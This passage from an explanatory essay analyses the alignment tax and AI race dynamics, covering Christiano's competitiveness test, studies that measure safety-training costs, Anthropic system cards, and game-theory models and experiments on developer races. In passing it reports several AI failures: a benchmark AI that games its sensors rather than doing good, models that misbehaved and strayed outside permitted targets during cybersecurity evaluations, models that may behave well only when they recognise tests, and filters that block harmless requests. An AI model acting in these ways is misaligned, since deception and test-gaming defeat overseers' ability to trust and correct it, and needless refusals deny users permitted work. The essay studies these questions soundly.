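| 10,000 units | 10 units (0.1%) | 100 units (1%) | 1,000 units (10%) |
| 1,000,000 units | 10 units (0.001%) | 1,000 units (0.1%) | 100,000 units (10%) |

The fixed and square-root overheads pass the test, and the proportional one fails. A discovery that anyone can reuse, such as a better way to choose training data, adds a nearly fixed overhead. A second AI that checks everything the first one does is more likely to add a proportional overhead, because the checker has to grow with the system.

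The difference between a fixed cost and a proportional one matters because growth compounds. Suppose a careless developer starts with 100 units, earns 100% on them every year and reinvests all of the income. A careful rival starts with the same amount but spends 10 units of each year's income on alignment. The careful developer has 90% as much as the careless one after ten years, and the same share after twenty. If it instead spends 10% of its income each year, it has 60% as much after ten years and 36% after twenty.

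One weakness of the test is that it describes only what happens eventually. A method that always takes 5,000 units passes, but it uses half of a 10,000-unit system. If systems of that size determine who holds power, it doesn't help that 5,000 units would be a trivial share of a later, larger system.

### The unaligned benchmark

Researchers need a benchmark to show that a safety method makes AI systems only slightly less competitive. In March 2018 Christiano described a particular AI system that he expected to be powerful and unsafe, and used it as the benchmark that aligned systems had to match.

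The benchmark system learns to choose actions by searching through possible sequences of moves, roughly as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. At the same time, it learns to predict what it will observe after each action and how people would score a sequence of actions and observations. It then looks for the sequences it predicts people would score highest. Christiano thought that such a system, with very powerful networks, could plausibly outcompete humans decisively.

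He expected it to go wrong much as the profit-maximising company would, because it is often easier to make the sensors show good things than to make good things happen. Its networks might also learn the wrong goals during training.

An aligned system has to perform about as well without these failures. Christiano wrote that the further researchers fall short of this, the stronger the pressure on everyone "to give up on aligned AI and take their chances." He thought his own research had a chance of producing a system that would perform nearly as well as the benchmark and do nothing terrible, but several problems had to be solved first. One was how to give human overseers enough AI help to judge the system's plans without adding much overhead.

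The gap between the benchmark and the aligned system is the alignment tax. In a later talk, Christiano divided the work on this tax into lowering it and getting people to pay it. Technical research lowers the tax, while laws, agreements and customers who insist on safety can get developers to pay it. Progress on either makes the other less urgent. If a government reliably fined developers 5% of their revenue for skipping alignment, the fine would be enough to make a 3% tax worth paying, but not a 30% one. So there is no single cost at which developers give up on safety. They can bear a higher tax if their rivals also pay it or if they have a large lead.

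### Does aligned AI have to cost more?

Wei Dai thought that aligning an AI with complex human values would probably take extra work. An aligned AI would be more complicated than one with a simple goal such as making paperclips, which would make it harder to design, maintain and secure. A system that relies on a human controller, for instance, gives attackers a person to target. Developers also have to preserve the AI's alignment each time they improve the design.

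He didn't expect researchers to find a fundamental obstacle either. He argued that efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible programs, but will probably take far more time and resources to build than unaligned ones, for many "messy" reasons. If so, developers who build aligned AIs will fall behind even though nobody will ever prove that competitive alignment is impossible.

Christiano replied that an aligned AI might not need a full account of human values. It could keep a group of people safe, gather resources for them and let them decide later what to do with the resources. The AI would have to understand what it means for people to be secure and in control, but it would not have to solve moral philosophy. Wei Dai answered that people are much harder to protect than software, which can copy itself, spread across many machines and redesign itself to resist attack. Christiano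 accepted that this might matter over a very long future but saw no reason to expect large losses in the meantime.

Christiano's reply answers the argument from complicated values fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to the point about maintenance. If developers have to check and repair alignment after every major change, the expense recurs, and the checks may become more expensive as the systems grow. Wei Dai's objection is most serious if the extra costs are proportional, because Christiano's test already allows for fixed costs.

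Rohin Shah objected to Christiano's standard, which required alignment methods to be competitive, secure against an adversary, and able to keep working as AI became more powerful. Shah thought these demands were very hard to meet and did not seem strictly necessary for a good outcome. Researchers might spend years trying to guarantee that a system was robust without either succeeding or proving it impossible. Meanwhile, the systems that developers actually trained might be robust enough never to fail catastrophically.

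As with MIRI's objection, Christiano thought that finding a fundamental obstacle would be useful, but Shah doubted that theoretical work would often find one. They disagreed less about the tax than it may seem, because Christiano agreed that society could accept some tax. A method with a 5% tax would miss his standard but might be adequate in a world with good regulation. Shah's objection matters most for how researchers spend their time, because researchers who insist on a zero tax may neglect methods with a small one.

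### Measuring the tax

Researchers who measure the alignment tax usually define it more narrowly than Christiano did. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. If a model's score falls from 80 to 77, the alignment tax is 3 points.

This definition makes the tax easy to measure, but it compares a model with an earlier stage of itself rather than with the best system a careless developer could build. It therefore misses whatever a developer loses by giving up a dangerous training method altogether. The safety training in these studies also often consists of teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. A developer may well want such refusals, but they are weak evidence of whether a model would deceive the developer or try to gain power.

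A lower test score need not deter developers. In an early case from 2022, OpenAI trained a language model called InstructGPT on human judgments of its answers. It did worse on some benchmarks than the model it was built from, but people preferred its answers. The training had made the model more useful to customers, so a developer who skipped it would have had a worse product.

Later work confirmed the losses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which training on human feedback weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Of the remedies compared, model merging, which combines the internal numbers of several versions of a model, worked best. According to the survey, such remedies have reduced the tax but not eliminated it.

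The tax can be much larger in reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) measured it in models that had become less safe as they learned to reason and were then trained on safety examples to restore their safety. Training on a dataset called DirectRefusal lowered reasoning accuracy by 15.16 points in a DeepSeek model and by 14.64 points in another model, LIMO. A second dataset, SafeChain, reduced accuracy less but was also less effective at making the models safe. A company that sells help with mathematics or programming would find it hard to accept a loss of 15 points.

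Some of this loss seems to come from crude training methods. Developers often take safety examples from another model or from people, so the examples don't resemble what the model in training would write. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether this mismatch contributed to the loss by rewriting the examples to fit the model. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher than after ordinary training on the DirectRefusal dataset and 21.2% higher than after ordinary training on another dataset, and the models stayed about as safe. Reasoning also declined more when the mismatch was larger. These gains are measured against models that had already lost accuracy to safety training, so they don't show how much of the loss remained.

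The amount of data also matters. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the results of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the two models El and Zou used, on people's preferences for more helpful answers. The table compares training on the full dataset with training on a random subset.

| Test | Before | Full dataset | Random selection |
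|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 68.78 | 66.22 | 68.22 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 80.55 | 70.68 | 80.20 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 83.62 | 81.57 | 83.11 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 66.46 | 62.80 | 59.15 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.91 | 76.27 | 83.17 |
| Average of the five tests | 76.86 | 71.51 | 74.77 |
| Alignment score | 61.64 | 65.40 | 64.80 |

The random selection produced 84% of the improvement in alignment with 39% of the average loss, but its programming score fell by 7.3 points instead of 3.7. Developers may therefore disagree about which version has the lower alignment tax, depending on what their customers use the model for.

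*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) makes the boldest claim, arguing that better training data eliminated the tax between two generations of Qwen models. Its evidence is a measure of how many attention heads, which are components inside the network, work together. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of cooperative heads rose from 3% in the older generation to 100% in the newer one. This evidence is indirect, because it describes the internals of small models rather than their performance. But if the claim holds up, the cost of alignment would be close to fixed, because a developer can reuse good data.

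The problem was still open in November 2026. *SAVeR²* (2026) again assumes that safety training trades away some reasoning performance, and proposes to avoid this loss by using training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards that a computer can verify.

Developers of commercial systems put safeguards around the model as well as training it, and these experiments leave out the usefulness lost to those safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Customers must get verified to use the new model for such work. The difference between generations can be large. In one early test, Opus 5.5 audited and fixed a body of code in under three hours, while Opus 5 had taken more than twenty.

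Anthropic deliberately accepts some loss of usefulness for safety. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company's filters will continue to block some harmless requests while it works on making them more accurate. This is a tax on safe deployment, not on alignment in Christiano's sense, because the filters would be useful even if the model were trying to do what its operator wanted. Either way, a customer who needs the blocked work done has a reason to go to a competitor.

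### How far alignment works on current models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could find ways to correct other models without making them less capable. They chose ten failures that already had tests, including deception, power seeking, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

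For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt took about half an hour on one graphics processor. The agents could see their scores on three to five safety tests, but another test was hidden. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a separate program rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

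The best methods reduced all ten failures, did better than the original model on every hidden test and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in almost all of the simulated conversations used as a further check. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's deception score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

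About three quarters of the methods trained a model partly on its own outputs. This fits the explanation that safety examples do less harm when they resemble the model's own outputs.

The study is good evidence that alignment training for failures people know how to measure can cause little loss of general capability, but weaker evidence that it causes none. The general tests covered only mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so they could have missed damage to programming ability. The check also rejected a method only if the loss was too large to attribute to chance. On a test with 500 questions, for example, a fall from 70% to 66% could pass. Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote in an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, that the methods preserved general capability. The later version has "largely preserves" and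 drops "reliably" from the title.

In a test closer to what a company would do, Chen and his co-authors had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. A weaker model can therefore do a good part of the work of aligning a somewhat stronger one, at least by this measure and for these ten failures.

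Anthropic's newest models also show no obvious conflict between alignment and performance. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the model's score as the best so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. The model also costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 and is better at most work. Outsiders can't measure the alignment tax from this, because they don't know how good Opus 5.5 would have been if Anthropic had ignored alignment. But any tax was small enough for capability and measured alignment to improve together.

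Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" for earlier models, and changed the rating after disclosing that its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. It admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests modelled on the failures, including an impossible hacking exercise that tempts a model to go outside its permitted targets. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi tentatively agreed that the risk was still low for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2.

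A low rating for catastrophic risk does not mean that a model is aligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its rating partly on the claims that current models are unlikely to be very capable of acting in secret and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent the worst harm. A more capable model with the same motives could therefore deserve a worse rating. Outsiders have also had limited means of checking the argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight.

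### Why the tax could rise

Current alignment methods are cheap partly because people or simple programs can judge the results. They can easily check whether a document supports a model's claim, but not whether a long plan for running a company is as good as it looks. If developers can no longer trust their own judgments of a system's behaviour, they will need a more expensive way to supervise it or a method nobody has found yet. For this reason, Chen and his colleagues say their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

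They also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because it takes longer to find out whether an alignment method works. Some failures may appear only after an AI has been working for days. If each attempt takes half an hour, 150 attempts run one after another take about three days. If each took two days, they would take ten months. Developers could run them at the same time, but they would have to pay for the extra computing power.

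Capabilities may advance before this work is finished. According to thezvi, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Automated alignment research could speed up too, and the low cost of the agents in the August study is a reason to think it will. The size of the alignment tax depends on whether capabilities research or alignment research speeds up more.

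Good scores on today's tests can't establish how large the alignment tax is. Anthropic says its own assessment is limited because a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and because models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If they do, a developer could measure a small tax because alignment training had mostly taught the model to behave well in tests.

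Developers may also get better performance from arrangements of AI agents that are harder to align. Anthropic researchers found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. If that holds more generally, a developer who avoids such teams gives up performance, and tests of single models won't measure that loss.

Finally, training for new abilities can undo earlier alignment work, as it did when the models in *Safety Tax* learned to reason. Chen and his colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If they don't, developers will have to repeat the alignment training whenever they make a model more capable, and Wei Dai's maintenance cost will grow each time.

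## What do models and experiments on AI races show?

Models of AI races show that developers can have good reasons to give up safety even when they would all be better off being careful. How much they give up depends on quantities that nobody has measured, such as how much a developer minds losing. The models also differ on whether a bigger danger slows a race. In experiments, people tend to take more risks after a rival has done so, but there is less evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

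### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that the world avoids a disaster, so if the winner chose 0.7, the risk of disaster is 30%. The losers' safety levels don't affect this risk, because their AI never comes into use.

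The model assigns each team a random capability between 0 and μ. A larger μ makes capability matter more to the result and cutting safety matter less. The model also includes a number *e*, called enmity, for how much a team minds losing. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

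In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams are in the same position, so we can suppose they all choose the same safety level *s*. This choice is stable only if no team can gain by changing its own level slightly.

Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *x*. The cut changes who wins only if the team would otherwise have lost to its best rival by less than *x*, which has a probability of about *x*/μ however many rivals there are. In that case, the team's payoff rises from (1 − *e*)*s* to about *s*, a gain of *es*. The expected benefit of the cut is therefore *esx*/μ.

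The cost comes from the cases in which the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n*. In those cases it has added *x* to the risk of disaster for nothing, so the expected cost is *x*/*n*. The benefit and the cost are equal when

*es*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*ne*).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose 1, which is full safety. When μ and *e* both equal 1, teams in a two-team race choose a safety level of 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50%. In a five-team race they choose 1/5, and the risk rises to 80%.

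Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win. A team's own safety level only matters if it wins, so it has less to lose by being careless. But this effect depends on enmity, *e*. If *e* were 0.1, ten teams would all choose full safety, and if *e* were 0, any number of teams would. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar number, *W*, in its model of two countries that can either race or accept a moratorium. *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, and the loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*, so a country has less reason to race when *W* is small.

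Each team in this model cuts safety for the same reason. The teams have no agreement to break, unlike the defectors in Christiano's argument. With two teams and *e* = 1, each has a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both could commit to full safety, each would expect 0.5. This is a race to the bottom in the strict sense, because the teams end up less safe than all of them would like.

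### Why more information can raise the risk

*Racing to the precipice* reports the surprising result that the danger increases as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

Suppose two teams know both teams' capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.1, and enmity is 1, meaning each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The trailing team can win if its safety level is more than 0.1 below the leader's, and it is willing to cut that level to zero. The leader can therefore be sure of winning only if its own safety level is no higher than 0.1, which means a 90% risk of disaster. If the leader were ahead by 0.6, it could be sure of winning with a safety level of 0.6, and the risk would be 40%.

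But large leads are unusual. When μ is 1, the best of *n* teams is ahead of the second best by 1/(*n* + 1) on average. With two teams the average lead is a third, so the average risk is 67%, compared with 50% when teams have no information. The table shows the risk of disaster at *e* = 1 when capability and safety matter equally (μ = 1) and when capability matters more (μ = 2).

| Teams | μ = 1, nothing known | μ = 1, everything known | μ = 2, nothing known | μ = 2, everything known |
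|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 80% | 82% |

Ignorance helps because a team that can't see its rivals doesn't know whether cutting safety would change the result. When two fully informed teams are close, both know that a small cut in safety will decide the race. Information makes the biggest difference when there are few teams and skill matters a lot, because ignorant teams would have been careful in those races.

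The abstract's claim is a little too strong when enmity is lower, because teams that already know their own capabilities can take less risk when they also learn each other's. For example, two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5 choose full safety if they know nothing. If each knows only its own capability, the average risk is about 56%. If both capabilities are public, the risk can be as low as 42%, because a team that is far behind knows it can't win and a team that is far ahead knows it can be careful and still win.

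The model leaves out much of what real developers could do. The teams choose their safety level once, so they can't watch each other and respond. They also can't sign an agreement or slow down together.

### People in a race

*To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race that lasts many rounds. Developers who act safely give up some payoff and move at normal speed, while those who ignore safety move faster but risk a personal setback. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a two-player version online for money.

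Each participant played a company competing with another participant's company. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5. A player also earned points in each round:

| Player's choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But the winner, unlike the loser, might then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

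These rules give players a strong reason to be slightly less safe than their rival. The next table shows a player's expected points in a nine-round race, the average length.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
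| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Unsafe get about 7 points each instead of the 59 they could have had. But a player whose rival always chooses Safe can win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once, and a player whose rival always chooses Unsafe gains slightly by doing the same.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but participants did not. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured separately by a choice between gambles, did not predict who would play Unsafe either.

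Fernández Domingos and Han's more interesting results come from analyses they had not planned in advance. In their simpler regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time. The type of regression they had planned gives a smaller and less certain effect, which narrowly misses the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.057).

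The evidence about players who had fallen behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34% (*p* = 0.048). That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. One step is a fairly large gap, because a rival gains only half a step each time it chooses Unsafe and the player chooses Safe. Without a control for the player's first-round choice, the increase in odds is about 27% and no longer significant (*p* = 0.113).

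The pattern also seems to reverse among players who had just chosen Unsafe, since those who were further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again. This may be partly because people who like playing Unsafe tend to get ahead. Averaged across all situations, the regressions show no clear link between being behind and playing Unsafe. The experiment therefore suggests that people who have been cautious may become less so as they fall behind, but it doesn't establish that falling behind generally makes people reckless.

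The experiment also leaves out the shared danger that makes AI races worrying, because a setback hurts only the player who wins. People might be more careful if their choices could harm others, or less careful if others would bear most of the harm. The stakes were a few pounds, and 44% of the participants came from South Africa. An AI company's managers have more time to think than the participants did, but their investors and employees may punish them for losing.

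### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a group that included both of those researchers repeated the game with AI players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) tested seven language models in races with two to five players. The group first checked whether the models understood the game, using 41 short questions about the rules, the current state of the race and the expected payoffs.

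Some models could recite the rules but could not keep track of the race or calculate what a choice was worth. Giving a model the correct arithmetic sometimes changed its later choices, and so did relabeling its answers, although the game stayed the same. An Unsafe choice may therefore result from an arithmetic mistake or the wording, so it is poor evidence that a model is willing to take risks.

The models had no common strategy. Two models could choose Unsafe equally often but respond very differently to a rival's last move or to being behind. In races with three to five players, the link between a player's position and its choices varied with the model and with the personality the researchers asked it to adopt. Adding players did not steadily increase or decrease Unsafe play. This is only weak evidence against Armstrong and colleagues' prediction about extra teams, because the payoffs also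 changed with group size. If everyone plays Safe, each player earns 1 point per round in a two-player race but loses 0.2 points per round in a five-player race.

Pham and colleagues call their results exploratory and specific to the models and prompts they tested. The study provides little evidence about how AI companies will behave, but it is a useful warning to anyone simulating a race with language models in place of people.

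### When two rivals can both hold back

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that, like real developers, can watch each other, slow down and speed up again. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI, from zero to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate *g*, which is slower than full speed. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster may happen at any moment, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

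A firm's profits grow with its own progress at a rate α and shrink with its rival's progress at a smaller rate β. Suppose that the disaster rate is a constant λ whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Two firms that start level at the threshold can race forever, or they can pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. If they discount future profits at a rate *r*, the value of each course, as a multiple of current profits, is

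racing: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ)  pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β). Below that level, the danger is too small to justify the lost growth, and the firms can't sustain an agreement to pace themselves. When λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α, racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't. Between the two levels, either outcome is stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

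With α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, the firms always race if λ is below 0.5, and constant racing is unstable if λ is above 1. Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or pace. At λ = 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing about 0.345, so both prefer to pace. But in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340, so the firms could be stuck in a race that neither wants.

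Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two levels fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that keeps pace with the threshold gives up much less growth. Alignment research can therefore both lower the danger directly and make an agreement easier to keep. It doesn't guarantee an agreement, because the firms may still race in the middle range, however close *g* comes to full speed.

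In this model, the leader shows restraint by waiting while the firm behind it races to catch up, and then the two advance together. A real company might find that hard to accept. The arrangement can also fail if the leader is already far above the threshold, since it would have to wait in danger for a long time and might prefer to keep its lead.

Secrecy makes restraint much harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival releases its new model. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. With the numbers above, pacing is stable only if the delay is shorter than about 0.61 units of time when λ is 0.9, or about 0.09 when λ is 0.6. If one unit is a year, these limits are roughly seven months and one month. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work within companies could shorten the delay.

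This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' result that information is dangerous, because the two models concern different kinds of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how strong their rivals are before making a single choice, so they know how much safety they have to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival is keeping its side of a bargain, and they can respond if it isn't.

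### Racing into shared ruin

Tan (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the model, two players decide whether to deploy AGI, and whoever deploys first gets most or all of its value. A disaster would hurt both players equally, whichever of them caused it. Tan argues that the size of the disaster then has no effect on when they deploy.

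Let *V* be the value of a working AGI, π the chance that it is aligned, *D* the cost of a disaster to each player, *I* the cost of deployment, and *S* the share of the value that goes to the player who comes second. The payoffs are

first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is part of both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares coming first with coming second. Coming first is better whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π). But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where a player prefers coming first to coming second even though deploying has a negative expected payoff.

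Suppose that *I* = 10, π = 0.5, *D* = 100, and the second player gets nothing. Each player would rather deploy first if AGI is worth more than 20, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if AGI is worth more than 120. At a value of 50, the first player expects to lose 35 and the second to lose 50. If the cost of disaster rises to 1,000, the upper limit rises to 1,020 but the lower one stays at 20, so the suicide region grows and neither player is deterred from deploying first.

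The calculation leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. In the example, both players would then get zero, which is better than losing 35. If each player expects the other to wait, waiting is the best choice for both, and a bigger disaster makes waiting more attractive. Tan rules out this outcome by assuming that the race is already under way and that each player can take the other's acceleration for granted. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the period before a race starts. In that model, cooperation can last if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of moving first.

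So Tan's result is best read as a claim about players who have given up on stopping each other. They make one irreversible decision, and waiting doesn't make anyone safer. Fudenberg and Koh's model differs mainly in that firms can pause, see what the other does and start again. A firm that slows down may persuade its rival to slow down too, which reduces the danger. The size of the prize also matters. Fudenberg and Koh's firms both earn more when they advance together, while in Tan's main case the second player gets nothing.

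*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three reasons to race: developers care less about the distant future, a disaster would also harm other people, and each developer wants to win the contest. Tan's players race because of the contest, so sharing the prize would help, but making them more patient or more afraid of the disaster wouldn't. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the second player gets about 45% of the value. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses Armstrong and colleagues' model to study a related idea, a promise by AI developers to share very large profits.

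Tan also considers players who each think they are more careful than their rival. The cost of disaster then no longer cancels out, because each player thinks that deploying first makes disaster less likely. If a player thinks its own AI is 10 percentage points more likely to be aligned than its rival's, and disaster has a cost of 100, this belief adds 10 to the perceived benefit of going first. That covers the whole cost of deployment in the example, so the player would rather deploy first however little AGI is worth. If both players think this way, at least one is wrong, and fear of disaster makes both race harder.

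### Can customers make safety pay?

In the models so far, safety slows a developer down, but customers may also pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. For example, travel agencies might use the model in a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice. These accidents cost the agencies money and damage their reputations. Both the supplier and the agencies can make them rarer by paying for more safety training.

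Competition between the agencies makes them spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. Taking those customers raises its own profit but not the industry's total.

The size of this effect depends on how many agencies there are and how similar their services are. If the services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and training reduces accidents at a particular rate, five agencies use about 53% more safety data than is best for the industry, and two agencies use about 15% more. But competition also reduces each agency's sales, which gives it less reason to spend on safety. As a result, each of the five agencies aims for about 17% less safety training than each of the two. Competition therefore improves safety compared with what a cartel would choose, but adding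 competitors doesn't necessarily improve it further.

The supplier may spend too little on safety because its fees capture only part of what the agencies gain from a safer model. The agencies would together be willing to pay more, but they don't end up doing so when each negotiates separately with the supplier. This matters for alignment because the supplier trains the underlying model and is in the best position to change it.

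In this model, customer demand can offset the pressure to cut safety if customers suffer from the accidents themselves and can tell which AI causes fewer of them. It also helps if training for safety doesn't make the product worse, which Tsoy assumes. These conditions are plausible for rude or badly informed chatbots, but much less so for an AI that hides its mistakes or serves its buyer well at other people's expense. The simulated voters in El and Zou's experiment, for instance, often preferred speeches that had become less honest.

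Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, and the main version of the model has only one AI supplier, so it can't show that demand for safety would slow a race between AI developers. It does show that "competition" is too broad a description of the danger, because competing over a product that customers can judge may improve safety, while competing to be first may reduce it.

### Do these models contain an alignment problem?

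None of these models includes an AI with its own aims. Most of them assume that safety costs speed, so they would apply just as well to a race to build a dangerous chemical plant. In *Racing to the Precipice*, any team can make its AI completely safe by accepting a lower score. The experiments with people and language models resemble an alignment problem even less, because "Unsafe" only means moving faster at the risk of losing the prize. Tsoy's model does include training that makes an AI behave better, but in that model more data always helps.

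Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's model come closer to representing the alignment problem. In Tan's, the chance that the AI is aligned rises towards certainty as researchers spend more time on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold can stand for progress in alignment research, but it rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. Both models therefore assume that alignment research will succeed if people wait long enough. If MIRI was right that aligning prosaic AGI is probably infeasible, waiting would help much less than it does in either model.

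A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model adds the alignment tax. In the original, full safety takes 1 point off a team's score. Suppose instead that it takes off *t* points, and that partial safety takes off proportionally fewer. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*tne*), again capped at 1, so they all choose full safety if *t* is no more than μ/(*ne*). With μ and *e* equal to 1, this limit is 0.5 points for two teams, 0.2 for five, and 0.1 for ten.

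The teams are less willing to pay if they know each other's capabilities. The table shows the risk of disaster with five teams.

| Cost of full safety (*t*) | Risk if nothing is known | Risk if everything is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 39% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 2% |

In the version of the model where teams have full information, even a small alignment tax leaves some risk, because two teams are sometimes almost level and a tiny cut in safety is enough to decide the race. Better alignment methods greatly reduce this risk well before the tax reaches zero, but a close race is safe only when the tax is very near zero. This supports Christiano's demand for competitive alignment methods, at least for developers who know they are nearly level and can't reach an agreement.

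## Would competition stay dangerous if every AI served its owner?

A method that aligned AI at no extra cost would remove developers' reason to cut safety. But the owners of aligned AI would still compete, and could use it to build dangerous things. For example, a government might order a perfectly obedient AI to design a biological weapon. In *Handling destructive technology*, Christiano accepted that solving alignment was, in this respect, "delaying the inevitable", because the world would need to coordinate sooner or later.

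### Is alignment worth solving if it only buys time?

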